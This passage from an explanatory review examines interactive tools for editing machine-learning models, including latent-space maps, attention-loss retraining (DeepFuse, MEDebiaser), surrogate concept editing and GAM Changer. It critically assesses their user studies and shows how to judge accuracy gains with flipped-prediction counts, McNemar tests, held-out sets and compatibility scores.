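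*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025), a close successor to SpaceEditing, keeps the projection fixed instead. It uses a small set of network layers to turn each representation into a position on the map, and freezes these layers after the first epoch. The same representation then always lands in the same place, so any movement must come from a change in the model. This removes the effects of random starts, rotations and flips. The map can still be distorted, and it can hide changes, because representations that differ only in ways the projection discards land on the same spot.

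#### Maps of adapted language models

Sevastjanova and colleagues compared versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, that other researchers had modified with adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights, so a developer can easily compare the model with and without it.

The tool draws each word once, at its position in the first model, instead of drawing lines between two maps. The size of the word's marker shows how many of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and a large, pale marker means little change. Rotation no longer affects the comparison. Unlike the Embedding Comparator, the tool finds these neighbours on the flat map, so if the projection wrongly places two words side by side, the count will include the error.

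A separate panel lets users check whether the projection created a pattern. It displays each word's full representation, without projection, as a column of 768 coloured pixels, one for each number. On one map of an adapter trained to recognise names, people and countries formed four clusters instead of two. The extra clusters contained rare first names and long country names. Their columns showed distinct patterns, so the projection had not created the clusters. But the cause may have been the tool's averaging rather than the adapter, because BERT splits many rare or long words into parts and the tool had averaged the parts' representations. Checking the projection is therefore not enough, since preparing the data for it can also create patterns.

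Another view avoids projection by giving the axes a meaning. It places each word by its similarity to one set of words, such as male pronouns, and to a contrasting set, such as female pronouns. The researchers used it to examine an adapter designed to remove gender bias. When they fed words to the model in isolation, most first names, including male ones, had moved closer to the female pronouns. When they used the same names in sentences, the difference between male and female names had disappeared. A user who saw only the first result would have concluded that the adapter had reversed the bias.

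The two specialists who tried this tool, both co-authors, liked being able to check for side effects outside the task an adapter was trained for. They also valued a third view, which compares the models' predictions and can show whether movement on a map affected behaviour.

#### Following groups

More recent tools are meant to show how whole groups of points change. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scatter of dots with a graph. Each node represents a cluster of similar inputs, and an edge joins two nodes whose clusters share inputs. The tool builds one graph for each version of a model and lays the graphs out together, so that nodes containing the same inputs appear in similar places. A user can then see that a cluster has split in two or several have merged, which a list of neighbour scores would not show directly.

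Yan and colleagues used it to compare BERT after two and after six epochs of fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). The result still depends on choices the user may not notice, such as how close two inputs must be to share a cluster. Laying out the graphs together also aligns matching regions, much as Emblaze does.

*LayerFlow* (2025) links maps of a language model's successive layers and indicates the quality of each projection. It compares layers rather than versions of a model, but both comparisons require tracking points across maps. The specialists who reviewed it found a flow diagram, in which bands show how groups split and join, more helpful than simple lines between maps.

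### What happened when people used these tools

The largest of these user studies tested the Embedding Comparator. Boggust and colleagues asked 15 people with experience of embeddings to compare two models of English, one trained on books from 1800–1810 and the other on books from the 1990s. Each person spent half the session with the tool and half in a programming notebook that included code for drawing maps and listing neighbours. Participants took an average of 1 minute 16 seconds to reach their first insight with the tool, compared with 8 minutes 13 seconds in the notebook. They reported an average of 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 in the notebook.

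The researchers counted an insight whenever someone identified a meaningful similarity or difference between the models, without scoring whether it was correct. Many insights clearly were correct, such as the observation that "aids" had shifted in meaning from helping to the disease. But a tool that puts the most changed words at the top of the screen will make all changes easier to report, including accidental ones. Nobody in the study had edited a model, so the results cover finding differences but not tracing them to a cause.

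The other comparison tools have been tested less thoroughly. Three specialists used Emblaze on their own data for two hours or more, with no other tool for comparison. One compared BERT with a version fine-tuned on facts about everyday objects, and used a Star Trail to find that "bagpipe" and "piccolo" had joined a cluster of musical instruments after the training. Another saw a large cluster jump from one side of the map to the other and correctly attributed it to UMAP's random start. This person was developing projection methods, and a newcomer might have mistaken the jump for a real change. All three were initially confused by the coloured stripes that summarised how much a selection varied between models. TopoAlign and LayerFlow report only preliminary comments from experts.

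Geissler and colleagues asked 14 participants, with widely varying experience of machine learning, to improve two classifiers in HILL. One sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the other recognised physical activities from wearable sensors. Participants rearranged the map at four points during training. HILL then added a loss based on where they had put the centre of each class, how tightly they had packed each class and how far apart they had moved the classes. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the validation set was 1.6 percentage points higher for photographs, at 87.3%, and 2.2 points higher for activities, at 75%.

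Even the worst results with HILL were better than ordinary training, although some participants pushed similar classes apart and others moved them together. One participant tried separating them and then considered doing "the exact opposite". If opposite edits can both beat the baseline, part of the benefit may come from the extra loss itself, whatever the user does. As with SpaceEditing, a comparison with automatic or random rearrangements would help to test this.

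Despite the frozen projection and a display of current accuracy, some participants could not tell whether their edits had mattered. One said, "The system is easy to use, but I'm obviously doing something wrong." Participants also rated how much they trusted their model and how well they understood the map, and both ratings varied with whether they had improved the model. Understanding a map should not depend on whether accuracy went up, so these ratings may reflect satisfaction with the result more than understanding of what had changed. Geissler and colleagues recommend showing users how each edit changed the latent space, which HILL did not do.

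*KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026), a tool for adjusting how a language model groups documents, shows side-by-side t-SNE maps of the collection before and after an adjustment. Users describe each topic by collecting keywords. In one example, a user interested in risk factors for COVID-19 puts "nicotine", "smoking" and "smoker" in one group and "cancer", "tumour" and "chemotherapy" in another. The tool finds documents containing these words, discards those that seem off-topic, and trains the model to bring documents on the same topic together.

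The researchers also provided evidence that the SpaceEditing maps lack by testing the change in the full space, where t-SNE could not affect the result. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when documents lie much closer to their own topic than to the other. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.97 for cancer and smoking, and from 0.08 to 0.48 for vehicles and medicine. They also counted how many of each document's ten nearest neighbours shared its topic, and this improved for every pair of topics they tried. Most of the documents they measured were not training examples, so the change had spread beyond the ones that the loss pulled together.

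Eight people then used KeySI to organise 120 product reviews by topics they chose themselves. After seeing the first result, they often clicked on dots that stood apart from the rest of the map, read the keywords or the full review, moved the review to another group and retrained the model. In one case, a search for bags as accessories had also returned reviews of dog bags, which the users excluded. Most participants agreed that the final result reflected their intentions.

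Zhu and colleagues conclude that being able to inspect the effect of feedback is "essential rather than optional". They observed that people rely on such displays when they have them, but every participant using KeySI had the before-and-after maps, so the study does not show that the maps led to better corrections. Relying on the map is also risky, because some of those isolated dots may be isolated only as a result of t-SNE. The researchers acknowledge this risk but did not test it. Users can partly guard against it by opening a review before moving it, since they can see when a review is ordinary and doesn't need to be moved. This doesn't help with a misplaced review that the map wrongly shows in the middle of the right cluster, because users have no reason to open it.

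## How can a tool show that a correction changed what the model relies on?

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. For instance, one that recognises boats by the water around them may miss a boat on a trailer. A model relies on a feature if removing or altering that feature would change its answer. Accuracy figures and maps of the latent space don't directly show which features a model relies on, so some tools compare saliency maps from before and after a correction. The most complete example is DeepFuse, the system in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*.

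### From a redrawn heatmap to a retrained network

DeepFuse makes its saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a common method for convolutional networks, which scan images for patterns. The last scanning layer produces small grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM estimates how strongly each grid affects the score for a class, adds the grids together using those estimates as weights, and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap. Researchers often call the highlighted area the model's attention.

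The user uploads a network and a set of labelled images to DeepFuse. An object detector that can recognise 80 kinds of object lists those it finds in the areas highlighted by the heatmaps, with the most frequent first. The user ticks the kinds that matter for the task. DeepFuse then sorts the heatmaps into "reasonable" and "unreasonable", and the user can overrule its choices with a click. For each unreasonable heatmap, the tool proposes a boundary around the relevant object, which the user accepts or redraws.

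The network then trains further to reduce two kinds of error together. In outline:

loss = prediction loss + λ × attention loss

The prediction loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attention loss is high when the heatmap departs from the user's boundary, and λ sets how much the attention loss counts. DeepFuse uses a version that tolerates rough or incomplete drawings. Training takes at least a few hours, so users have to come back later for the result.

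### The evaluation screen

The results open with a table that divides the test images into four groups and shows how the share in each has changed. For a network that recognises boats, the groups would be these:

| | Heatmap on the boat | Heatmap on the water |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Reasonable accurate | Unreasonable accurate (a "lucky guess") |
| **Wrong answer** | Reasonable inaccurate | Unreasonable inaccurate |

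An accuracy figure would count the lucky guesses as successes. The researchers see the most room for improvement in the unreasonable inaccurate group, because moving the highlight to the right object might also correct the answer.

The size of each group depends on what counts as reasonable, and DeepFuse offers three settings. The strict one accepts a heatmap only if it covers nothing but relevant objects, the moderate one requires most of it to be relevant, and the relaxed one accepts any overlap. A separate chart shows a score called intersection over union, or IoU:

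IoU = area in both the heatmap and the object ÷ area in at least one of them

The Embedding Comparator applies the same calculation to lists of neighbours. Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 squares and a boat covers 40 of them.

| Highlighted area | IoU | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 squares, 5 of them on the boat | 0.09 | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Reasonable |
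| 20 squares, all on the boat | 0.50 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| 60 squares, including the whole boat | 0.67 | Unreasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |

The third heatmap has the highest IoU even though a third of it lies on water, because IoU increases as a heatmap covers more of the object. A network that recognises boats by their sails alone would score lower, even though sails are a legitimate cue. The relaxed setting accepts even the first heatmap, which is mostly water, so a developer could make the four-group table look better just by changing the setting.

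DeepFuse also shows each test image's heatmaps from different versions of the network side by side. These comparisons are easy to read, but a few striking pairs may not be typical. One engineer the researchers interviewed before designing the tool said judging a model by selected heatmaps felt like "cherry picking". The table and the IoU chart reduce this risk because they cover every test image.

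### How much of the gain came from the user?

DeepFuse compares three networks: the original, one retrained without the user's attention edits, and one retrained with them. Most before-and-after displays leave out the second network, but the researchers' experiment shows why it matters.

The researchers recruited 12 developers, eight of whom described themselves as experienced, to improve a network that labelled photographs of people as male or female. (They acknowledged that two categories cannot represent gender diversity.) To give the network a fault, they had put a green star in the corner of a third of the training photographs of men. In the validation and test photographs, only the women had stars. The network correctly labelled 74% of photographs without stars but only 43.8% of the validation set, where it labelled more than three-quarters of the women as men.

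Participants spent about 25 minutes correcting heatmaps. They returned the next day and spent about 20 minutes examining the results on the test set.

| Network | Accuracy | Average IoU | Reasonable heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Retrained without attention edits | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Retrained with attention edits (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

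Retraining without the attention edits raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, and the edits added about 4 more. A display with only the first and last rows would suggest that the user had raised it by all 35. The edits accounted for about a ninth of the gain in accuracy but nearly half of the gain in IoU, as one would expect if the attention loss changed the heatmaps more than it changed the network's answers.

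Even the 4 points are hard to interpret. The network seems to have retrained on the validation photographs, where stars appeared only on women. The test photographs followed the same pattern, so a network could have scored well by reversing its old rule about stars instead of dropping it. Both retrained networks did better on this test than the original had done on photographs without stars, but this may be because they learned from the extra photographs or because they used the stars to identify women. The attention edits should have discouraged the use of stars, but checking this would require one test without stars and another with the stars on men.

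The researchers also report that the edited networks were significantly more accurate than the unedited one (p < 0.00001). They used a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks two sets of results together and calculates how likely they would be to separate this clearly by chance. Each set had 12 results, and every edited result was higher than every unedited one. If the results had come from 24 separately trained networks, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 2.7 million.

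However, the unedited side appears to be one network counted 12 times, because the paper describes only the edited results as an average of 12 models. If so, that network would have a 1 in 13 chance (about 8%) of coming last even if editing made no difference, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. All 12 edited networks beat that particular network, but to show that they would beat retraining in general, the researchers would have to repeat the unedited training with different random starts.

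A further comparison could show whether an improvement comes from the content of the edits or from adding any attention loss at all. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained one image model on records of where people had looked in pictures, and another on the same amount of data with the records matched to the wrong pictures. The first model's saliency maps agreed better with people's gaze, so the benefit came from the correct records and not just from more human data. A similar test of DeepFuse could pair users' boundaries with the wrong images. Training a network on DeepFuse's own suggested boundaries would also show how much the user's redrawing added.

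### What users made of the results

The 12 DeepFuse participants rated the tool's effectiveness at improving the network 6.08 out of 7 on average. When they compared it with their usual methods, the average was 5.5, and two participants who preferred their own approach gave it a 2. All 12 used the four-group table to identify the effect of the star, which suggests the display helped them understand the fault. The study did not test whether they could predict the retrained network's answers or estimate how much of the improvement came from their edits.

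DeepFuse retrained overnight on a whole batch of edits and reported their combined effect. Two participants wanted to see the effect of each adjustment instantly, which would have helped them learn which corrections mattered. One of them also wanted a measure of heatmaps that had moved from the right place to the wrong one, which would make this kind of side effect easier to find.

A more recent tool, described in *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025), gives doctors a similar way to correct networks that read medical images. A doctor draws polygons around the areas that should have influenced a diagnosis, and the network trains on its labels and the polygons together. After each round, the results screen adds a new column of heatmaps for test images, with green borders marking correct predictions and red borders marking errors. A chart tracks the number of correct predictions, and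 a button shows more technical measures.

Shi and colleagues made the same three-way comparison as the DeepFuse team, using 100 chest X-rays that doctors had marked. They measured AUC, which reflects how well a network ranks positive cases above negative ones and is 0.5 for random guessing. The original network scored 0.613. Further training without the attention loss did not change the score, and adding the loss raised it to 0.675. Unlike in the DeepFuse experiment, extra training alone did not explain the gain. The network was still weak, with a precision of 0.160, so about five in six of its positive findings were wrong.

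Six ear, nose and throat doctors then used the tool on images of ears, each paired with an engineer who helped review the results. The doctors gave it an average of 5.67 out of 7 for reducing errors on rare conditions, and the engineers gave it 4.83. Several doctors pointed to heatmaps that had moved towards the right areas, while two engineers said the performance measures had barely changed. One doctor said, "my ideas are now directly and accurately represented in the model". With so few people, the difference in ratings may be due to chance, or the heatmaps may have given the doctors a more favourable impression than the performance figures supported.

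### When the heatmap changes more than the model

The attention loss directly trains a network to produce heatmaps that match the user's drawings, so better heatmaps after training are weak evidence that the network relies on different features. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise it.

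Grad-CAM has a particular weakness here because it assumes that each cell of the network's internal grids mostly carries information from the matching part of the image. This usually holds after ordinary training, but *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) notes that networks can easily learn to break this link when they train on such heatmaps. Information about a star in the corner could end up in a central cell, and the heatmap would then show it over the person. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks whose Grad-CAM heatmaps showed no use of the background even though it still affected their decisions.

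Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tested for this problem by adding shapes to images. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise three dog breeds from photographs in which a circle, square or triangle in the background indicated the breed. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with each shape paired with the wrong breed. The table gives the average F1 scores.

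| Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| GAIN, trained on Grad-CAM heatmaps | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| ISNet, trained on LRP heatmaps | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

Training on Grad-CAM heatmaps made almost no difference. It helped more in an experiment with faces, but misleading shapes still lowered the score considerably.

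ISNet's scores stayed level in all three of the team's experiments with planted shapes. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which works back from the network's output through each layer to divide responsibility among the pixels. During training, ISNet penalises any responsibility assigned to the background. Its score on the dogs was close to the 0.556 that an ordinary network reached after training without any shapes, so it had ignored the shapes without becoming worse at recognising dogs. Training on explanations can therefore change what a network relies on, at least with a suitable kind of heatmap. On images with the original shapes, ISNet scored much lower than the network that relied on them, so a user who tested only on those images would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

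Dembinsky and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond Grad-CAM. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading clues to the type of garment: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then used the same outlines to train some networks with an attention loss based on a different kind of heatmap, and others on extra copies of the images with everything outside the garment removed.

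The attention losses increased the share of the heatmap on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the clues no longer matched the garments, the networks trained with these losses were at most 1.6 points more accurate than the original. Training on the cut-out garments raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, which the researchers could remove cleanly, and less well for the tint, which also covered the garment.

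They measured reliance more directly by showing each network the garment without the clue and the clue without the garment:

preference for the object = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the clue alone

Suppose a network is right 50% of the time from the garment alone and 80% from the square alone. Its preference for the garment is the first figure minus the second, or −30 points. If a correction changes those figures to 65% and 35%, the preference rises to +30. A tool could show this number before and after an edit, although someone would first have to identify the clue and find a way to isolate it.

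In one case, training with a combination of losses made a network more accurate and shifted both its preference and its heatmaps towards the garment. But tests that altered the highlighted pixels showed that the heatmaps had become a poorer guide to what affected the network's answers. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps had shifted further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had. The original heatmaps may have looked worse because they correctly showed that the network was using the square.

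Dembinsky and colleagues still think explanation-based training with an attention loss can be useful when the target heatmap has a sound causal basis, as in earlier work that used the physical stress around a crack to teach a network where to find the crack's tip. *CAMAL* (2026) also distinguishes between a heatmap that covers the right region and one that reflects what affects the decision. Its method, which trains on precise outlines of objects, improved both properties, the second by more than 35%.

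Heatmaps are still a good way to discover that a network may be relying on a star or a patch of water. To test whether a correction has worked, a tool can remove the star and check whether the network's answers change. DeepFuse's designers had everything they needed for this test, since they had added the stars themselves.

### Editing a stand-in for the model

Some tools let users edit named concepts, such as "wheel" or "television stand", instead of areas of an image. This makes a correction easier to express, but the model they edit may not be the one they want to fix.

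*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) used this approach with a network, called the target, that lists the objects in photographs. Because the target's workings are hard to explain, the tool builds a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the target's answers. The tool scores each image for the presence of 584 concepts. For each kind of object, the surrogate multiplies these scores by a separate set of weights and adds up the results. The tool adjusts the weights until the surrogate's predictions are close to the target's.

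The user clicks "like" to raise a concept's weight or "dislike" to lower it. The surrogate then retrains, keeping each liked concept at no less than 1.1 times its original weight and each disliked concept at no more than 0.9 times. In one example, "crt screen" had a weight of 0.165 for television monitors, so liking it would keep the weight at about 0.18 or higher. The rule makes sense only for positive weights, because liking a concept with a weight of −0.2 would set a minimum of −0.22, which would not force the weight up.

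Before an edit, InterVLS shows a small chart estimating how changing each concept's weight would affect performance if the others stayed the same. After the edit, two rings show the target's score beside the surrogate's, and shaded bars show where only one of them was right. Like BrainCel, InterVLS also logs past edits and the change in performance after each one.

Ten computer science students used it to improve the surrogate's recognition of bicycles and television monitors. All of them raised the surrogate's score above the target's, taking an average of seven minutes for bicycles and four for monitors. One student kept each round of edits small to trace every effect to its source. But every edit also triggered more training, and the study did not test a version trained for the same time without edits. A gain recorded in the log as the effect of a concept could therefore have come from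 the extra training.

The target's ring never moved, because nothing the students did could change the target. One student said, "I can just vote for the concepts and the model will update", but the votes updated only the surrogate. A company that made these edits and kept using the target would get the same answers as before. It could use the surrogate instead, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such models might suit devices with little computing power.

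The surrogate's weights also may not show what the target relies on, because they describe the surrogate's own calculations, and two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Kulesza and colleagues gave this warning about explaining a network through a simpler model. The surrogate and target also sometimes gave different answers. Before any edits, the target scored 99.94% and the surrogate 90.72% on a measure of how well each model ranked images containing dogs above the rest. Editing may widen such differences, since a surrogate that outperforms the target is no longer imitating it closely.

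One way to avoid this problem is to edit a model that uses the concepts in its own predictions. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants inspected two such image classifiers and marked concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as snow in a model that recognises wolves. The researchers had added some potentially misleading concepts to one model's list. Removing a concept and retraining changes the classifier itself, so its new predictions can show whether the correction worked. The retrained model still needs testing on wolves without snow, because other concepts may contain some of the same information.

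Another option is to switch a concept off while the model is running. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for models that answer questions about images. The tool shows which visual concepts the model has detected and which of them seem to influence each word, then suggests a set of internal features to switch off together. If the answer changes when only those features are off, the model was relying on something they encode. The features may encode more than the concept's name suggests, so users still need to check what else they respond to.

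## What does a rise in accuracy after an edit tell the user?

Removing a planted star shows whether a network still relies on it, but users usually also want to know whether an edit has made the model better at its task. Many tools address this with an accuracy cue, which is a number, arrow or chart showing that the model's accuracy has changed.

Suppose a user corrects a network that recognises boats. The tool then tests the old and new versions on 200 held-out photographs, 150 taken by day and 50 at night. The new version gets 12 photographs right that the old one got wrong, and gets 6 wrong that the old one got right.

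| Photographs | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 150 (75%) | 156 (78%) | 12 | 6 |
| 150 by day | 120 (80%) | 132 (88%) | 12 | 0 |
| 50 at night | 30 (60%) | 24 (48%) | 0 | 6 |

A single overall figure, like the one in SpaceEditing's two boxes, would show only a rise of 3 percentage points. Figures by subgroup would also show that the network had become worse at night, but only if someone had separated the photographs by time of day. With a list of flipped predictions, the user can find the problem without grouping the photographs in advance, by opening the six newly misclassified ones and noticing that they are all dark. However, the tool needs the correct labels to tell a fix from a break. EluciDebug's grey backgrounds marked both the same way.

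### An edit that affected 28 patients

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a tool that shows an edit's effect on accuracy at several scales. It works on generalised additive models, or GAMs, which score each feature of a case separately and add up the scores:

total = baseline + score for feature 1 + score for feature 2 + …

In a GAM that predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die, one curve gives the score for every age and another gives the score for every temperature. In GAM Changer, the user selects part of a curve and moves, flattens or smooths it. The tool then recalculates the predictions without retraining the model or changing the other curves. Any difference in the predictions must therefore come from the edit rather than from extra training, and only patients whose values fall in the selected part of the curve can be affected.

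A metrics panel compares the original model, the model after the previous edit and the current one. The user can calculate the figures for all loaded cases, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a slice, such as all women.

The team used the tool on a pneumonia model that predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger. This may have been because the data included few patients that old, or because people who live that long are unusually resilient. The physicians on the team feared that using the model would deprive very old patients of care, so the team raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones.

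Accuracy across the 5,000 loaded patients fell by 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points, because the model now wrongly predicted that two survivors would die. Both were among the 28 patients whom the edit affected, and accuracy for that group fell by about 7 percentage points. A display that rounded overall accuracy to the nearest tenth of a percentage point might have shown no change. Wang and colleagues note that overall figures barely change after an edit to a small part of one curve.

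Another panel compares the affected patients with the rest of the data. It showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 patients were women, who live longer on average. The comparison helps users find subgroups they might not have thought to check.

A good edit can lower a model's measured accuracy. The same model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat patients with asthma sooner and more intensively. The team removed asthma's effect on the prediction so that a hospital using the model to decide whom to admit would not turn these patients away. But the recorded outcomes include the benefit of the extra care, so the safer model could score worse when tested against them.

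The 5,000 patients were also a random sample of the training data. The model had fitted its original curves to these patients' outcomes, so the comparison favoured those curves over the edited ones. GAM Changer accepts a separate validation set, which would make the comparison fairer.

GAM Changer saves a copy of the model after each edit, with the time and a note that the user can expand to explain the reason. Users can return to any earlier version, and must review and confirm all their edits before saving the final model. One of the seven data scientists who tried the tool thought this history would be useful to auditors.

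The seven participants found the tool easy to use, rating it 6.14 out of 7 on average, but the study did not test whether they would notice a harmful edit. They also disagreed about what counted as an improvement, and accuracy figures could not have settled the disagreement. In a model that predicted whether people would repay loans, applicants with very little debt received a lower score than those with slightly more. Five participants found this plausible, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not "punish people with no debt".

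### Twelve fixed, six broken

The boat network's 3-point gain could also be luck. The old and new versions were both right or both wrong on 182 of the 200 photographs, so only the 18 flipped predictions help to decide which version is better. If the edit had no overall tendency to help or harm, each flip would be as likely to be a break as a fix.

Eighteen tosses can fall in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, equally likely ways, and 31,180 of these contain at least 12 heads. A result of 12 broken and 6 fixed would have been just as uneven, so the test counts both directions:

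p = 2 × 31,180 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.24

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. An edit with no overall tendency to help or harm would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four, so the gain is well short of significance at the usual 5% threshold. That one-in-four figure, the p-value, is different from the probability that the edit was useless, which also depends on how plausible the edit was to begin with.

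The same rise in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many predictions flipped.

| Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy on 200 photographs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +3 points | 0.03 |
| 12 | 6 | +3 points | 0.24 |
| 36 | 30 | +3 points | 0.54 |

A tool that displays only "75% → 78%" therefore leaves out the numbers needed to judge the gain. It could instead report "12 fixed, 6 broken" and give a range for the likely change on similar photographs. A common approximation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one set of photographs to another:

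standard error = √(12 + 6 − (12 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 2.1 points

Adding and subtracting about twice this amount gives a 95% range from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. The interface might display, "Accuracy rose by 3 points on these photographs, but there are too few of them to be sure that the new version is better." With 800 photographs and the same proportions of fixes and breaks, the range would narrow to a gain of 1 to 5 points. The interface could also show a green arrow only when the whole range is above zero.

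A high p-value does not show that the edit did nothing, since 18 predictions did change. All 12 daytime flips were fixes and all 6 nighttime flips were breaks. If the user had decided in advance to check day and night separately, the p-values would be about 0.0005 and 0.03. The overall result is uncertain partly because the edit seems to have helped by day and harmed at night. But a user who looked through many groups after seeing the flips would probably find an uneven split somewhere by chance.

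These calculations also compare only two particular networks. Retraining with the same edits from a different random start might give another result. Even a gain too large to be due to luck may have come mostly from extra training, as in the DeepFuse experiment.

### Checking the same photographs again

The test assumes that the user makes one edit and checks it once. But interactive tools encourage people to try an edit, look at the score, undo the edit if the score falls, and try another.

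Suppose the user tries ten edits to the boat network. Each edit flips the result on 18 of the 200 photographs, with fixes and breaks equally likely. A typical edit will move accuracy up or down by about 2 points. If the user keeps the highest-scoring edit, it will on average score about 3 points above the original, even though none of the edits made the network better. The user has picked the edit that happened to suit these photographs, and the gain should disappear on new ones.

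This is a form of overfitting, in which a model performs better on the examples used to build it than on new ones. The network never trained on the 200 photographs, but the user's choices depended on them, so they are no longer an independent test. The usual solution is to keep two sets of photographs out of training. The tool uses one, the development set, for feedback, and the user checks the final model once on the other, the test set.

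### Twenty-five people choose words

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) used this arrangement to see whether the gains people saw while editing carried over to new data. They recruited 25 researchers and students who had taken machine learning courses or built models. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to sort them into positive and negative. Another 100 reviews formed the development set and 2,500 formed the test set.

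The classifier used about 6,460 words and short phrases, and participants judged 56 of the most informative single words. For each word, they saw ten snippets from reviews and the classifier's F1 score on the development set with and without it. If they marked the word as irrelevant, the tool removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next word.

Participants removed 28 words on average, and about half of these removals went against the score on the screen. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. The fall could be chance (p = 0.23), so the experiment does not show that the edits did harm. But the 4-point gain in development F1 was a poor guide to performance on new reviews.

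The feedback for individual words may have been mostly noise. Including or excluding a single word typically changed the development score by 4 or 5 points, which is a lot for one feature among thousands. The development set had 100 reviews, so classifying a few of them differently could produce such a change. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees built partly at random, so random variation between training runs may also have contributed to the change.

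Wu and colleagues also studied how people weighed the score against their own knowledge. In a separate experiment, 100 online workers judged 56 words shown beside made-up scores. For "amazing", the score was 52 with the word and 94 without it. Workers relied on a word's meaning about three times as heavily as on the score, and took longer when the two conflicted. The 25 practitioners weighed meaning and score in a similar way. They rated the score's importance at only 1.96 out of 5, although it had influenced their choices.

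The researchers then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with film reviews, tweets and emails, using three kinds of classifier. Some simulated users followed the score, some the words' meanings, and others combined the two. One strategy was to find the worst-classified document and change words until the classifier got it right, as a user might after seeing a mistake. Overall, none of these approaches reliably improved F1 on the test data.

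Edits tended to help when the simulated user had 500 labelled examples to divide between training and development, and to do harm when the user had 5,000. This may help explain why word edits worked well in EluciDebug, which started with only ten labelled messages. The researchers suggest that labelling more examples may often be a better use of people's time than choosing words, which fits what happened when Kulesza and colleagues retrained their participants' classifiers on every word.

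Wu and colleagues do not conclude that interactive machine learning fails in general. Their participants could only keep or remove words, were working on someone else's problem, and were told little about how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend telling users more about the model before inviting edits. They also suggest a reusable holdout, a method that limits how much users can learn about the held-out examples from repeated checks, partly by adding random noise to the reported scores.

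### When a more accurate model is harder to use

A real gain in accuracy can still leave a user worse off. People who work with a model learn where it makes mistakes and check its answers there. If an edit shifts the mistakes to other kinds of input, they may keep checking the old cases and trust answers that are now unreliable. For example, the designer who deleted "invoice" from the mail filter may have stopped watching for fake bills because the filter used to catch them.

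In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could press "compute" to get the right answer, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

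The effect of an update depends on which objects the new errors affect. The table below assumes that 20 in every 100 objects are blue squares, that Marvin is wrong about all of them before the update, and that the worker always presses "compute" for blue squares and accepts Marvin's advice on everything else.

| Marvin's errors in 100 objects | Marvin's accuracy | Advice accepted | Worker earns |
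|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blue squares | 80% | 80 right, 0 wrong | $3.20 |
| 15 blue squares | 85% | 80 right, 0 wrong | $3.20 |
| 15 other objects | 85% | 65 right, 15 wrong | $0.20 |

Both updates make Marvin equally accurate, and a worker who learned the new pattern could earn $3.40 after either one. But until then, the worker would lose almost all of their earnings after the second update.

In the experiment, workers judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. The workers earned more if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust the updated one.

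Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves the old model's correct answers with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

The boat network's old version got 150 photographs right, and the new version still gets 144 of them right, so the score is 0.96. Of those 150 photographs, 30 were taken at night, and the new version still gets 24 of these right, so the score for night photographs is 0.80. A user who relied on the network mainly at night would notice many more new errors than they would expect from the overall score.

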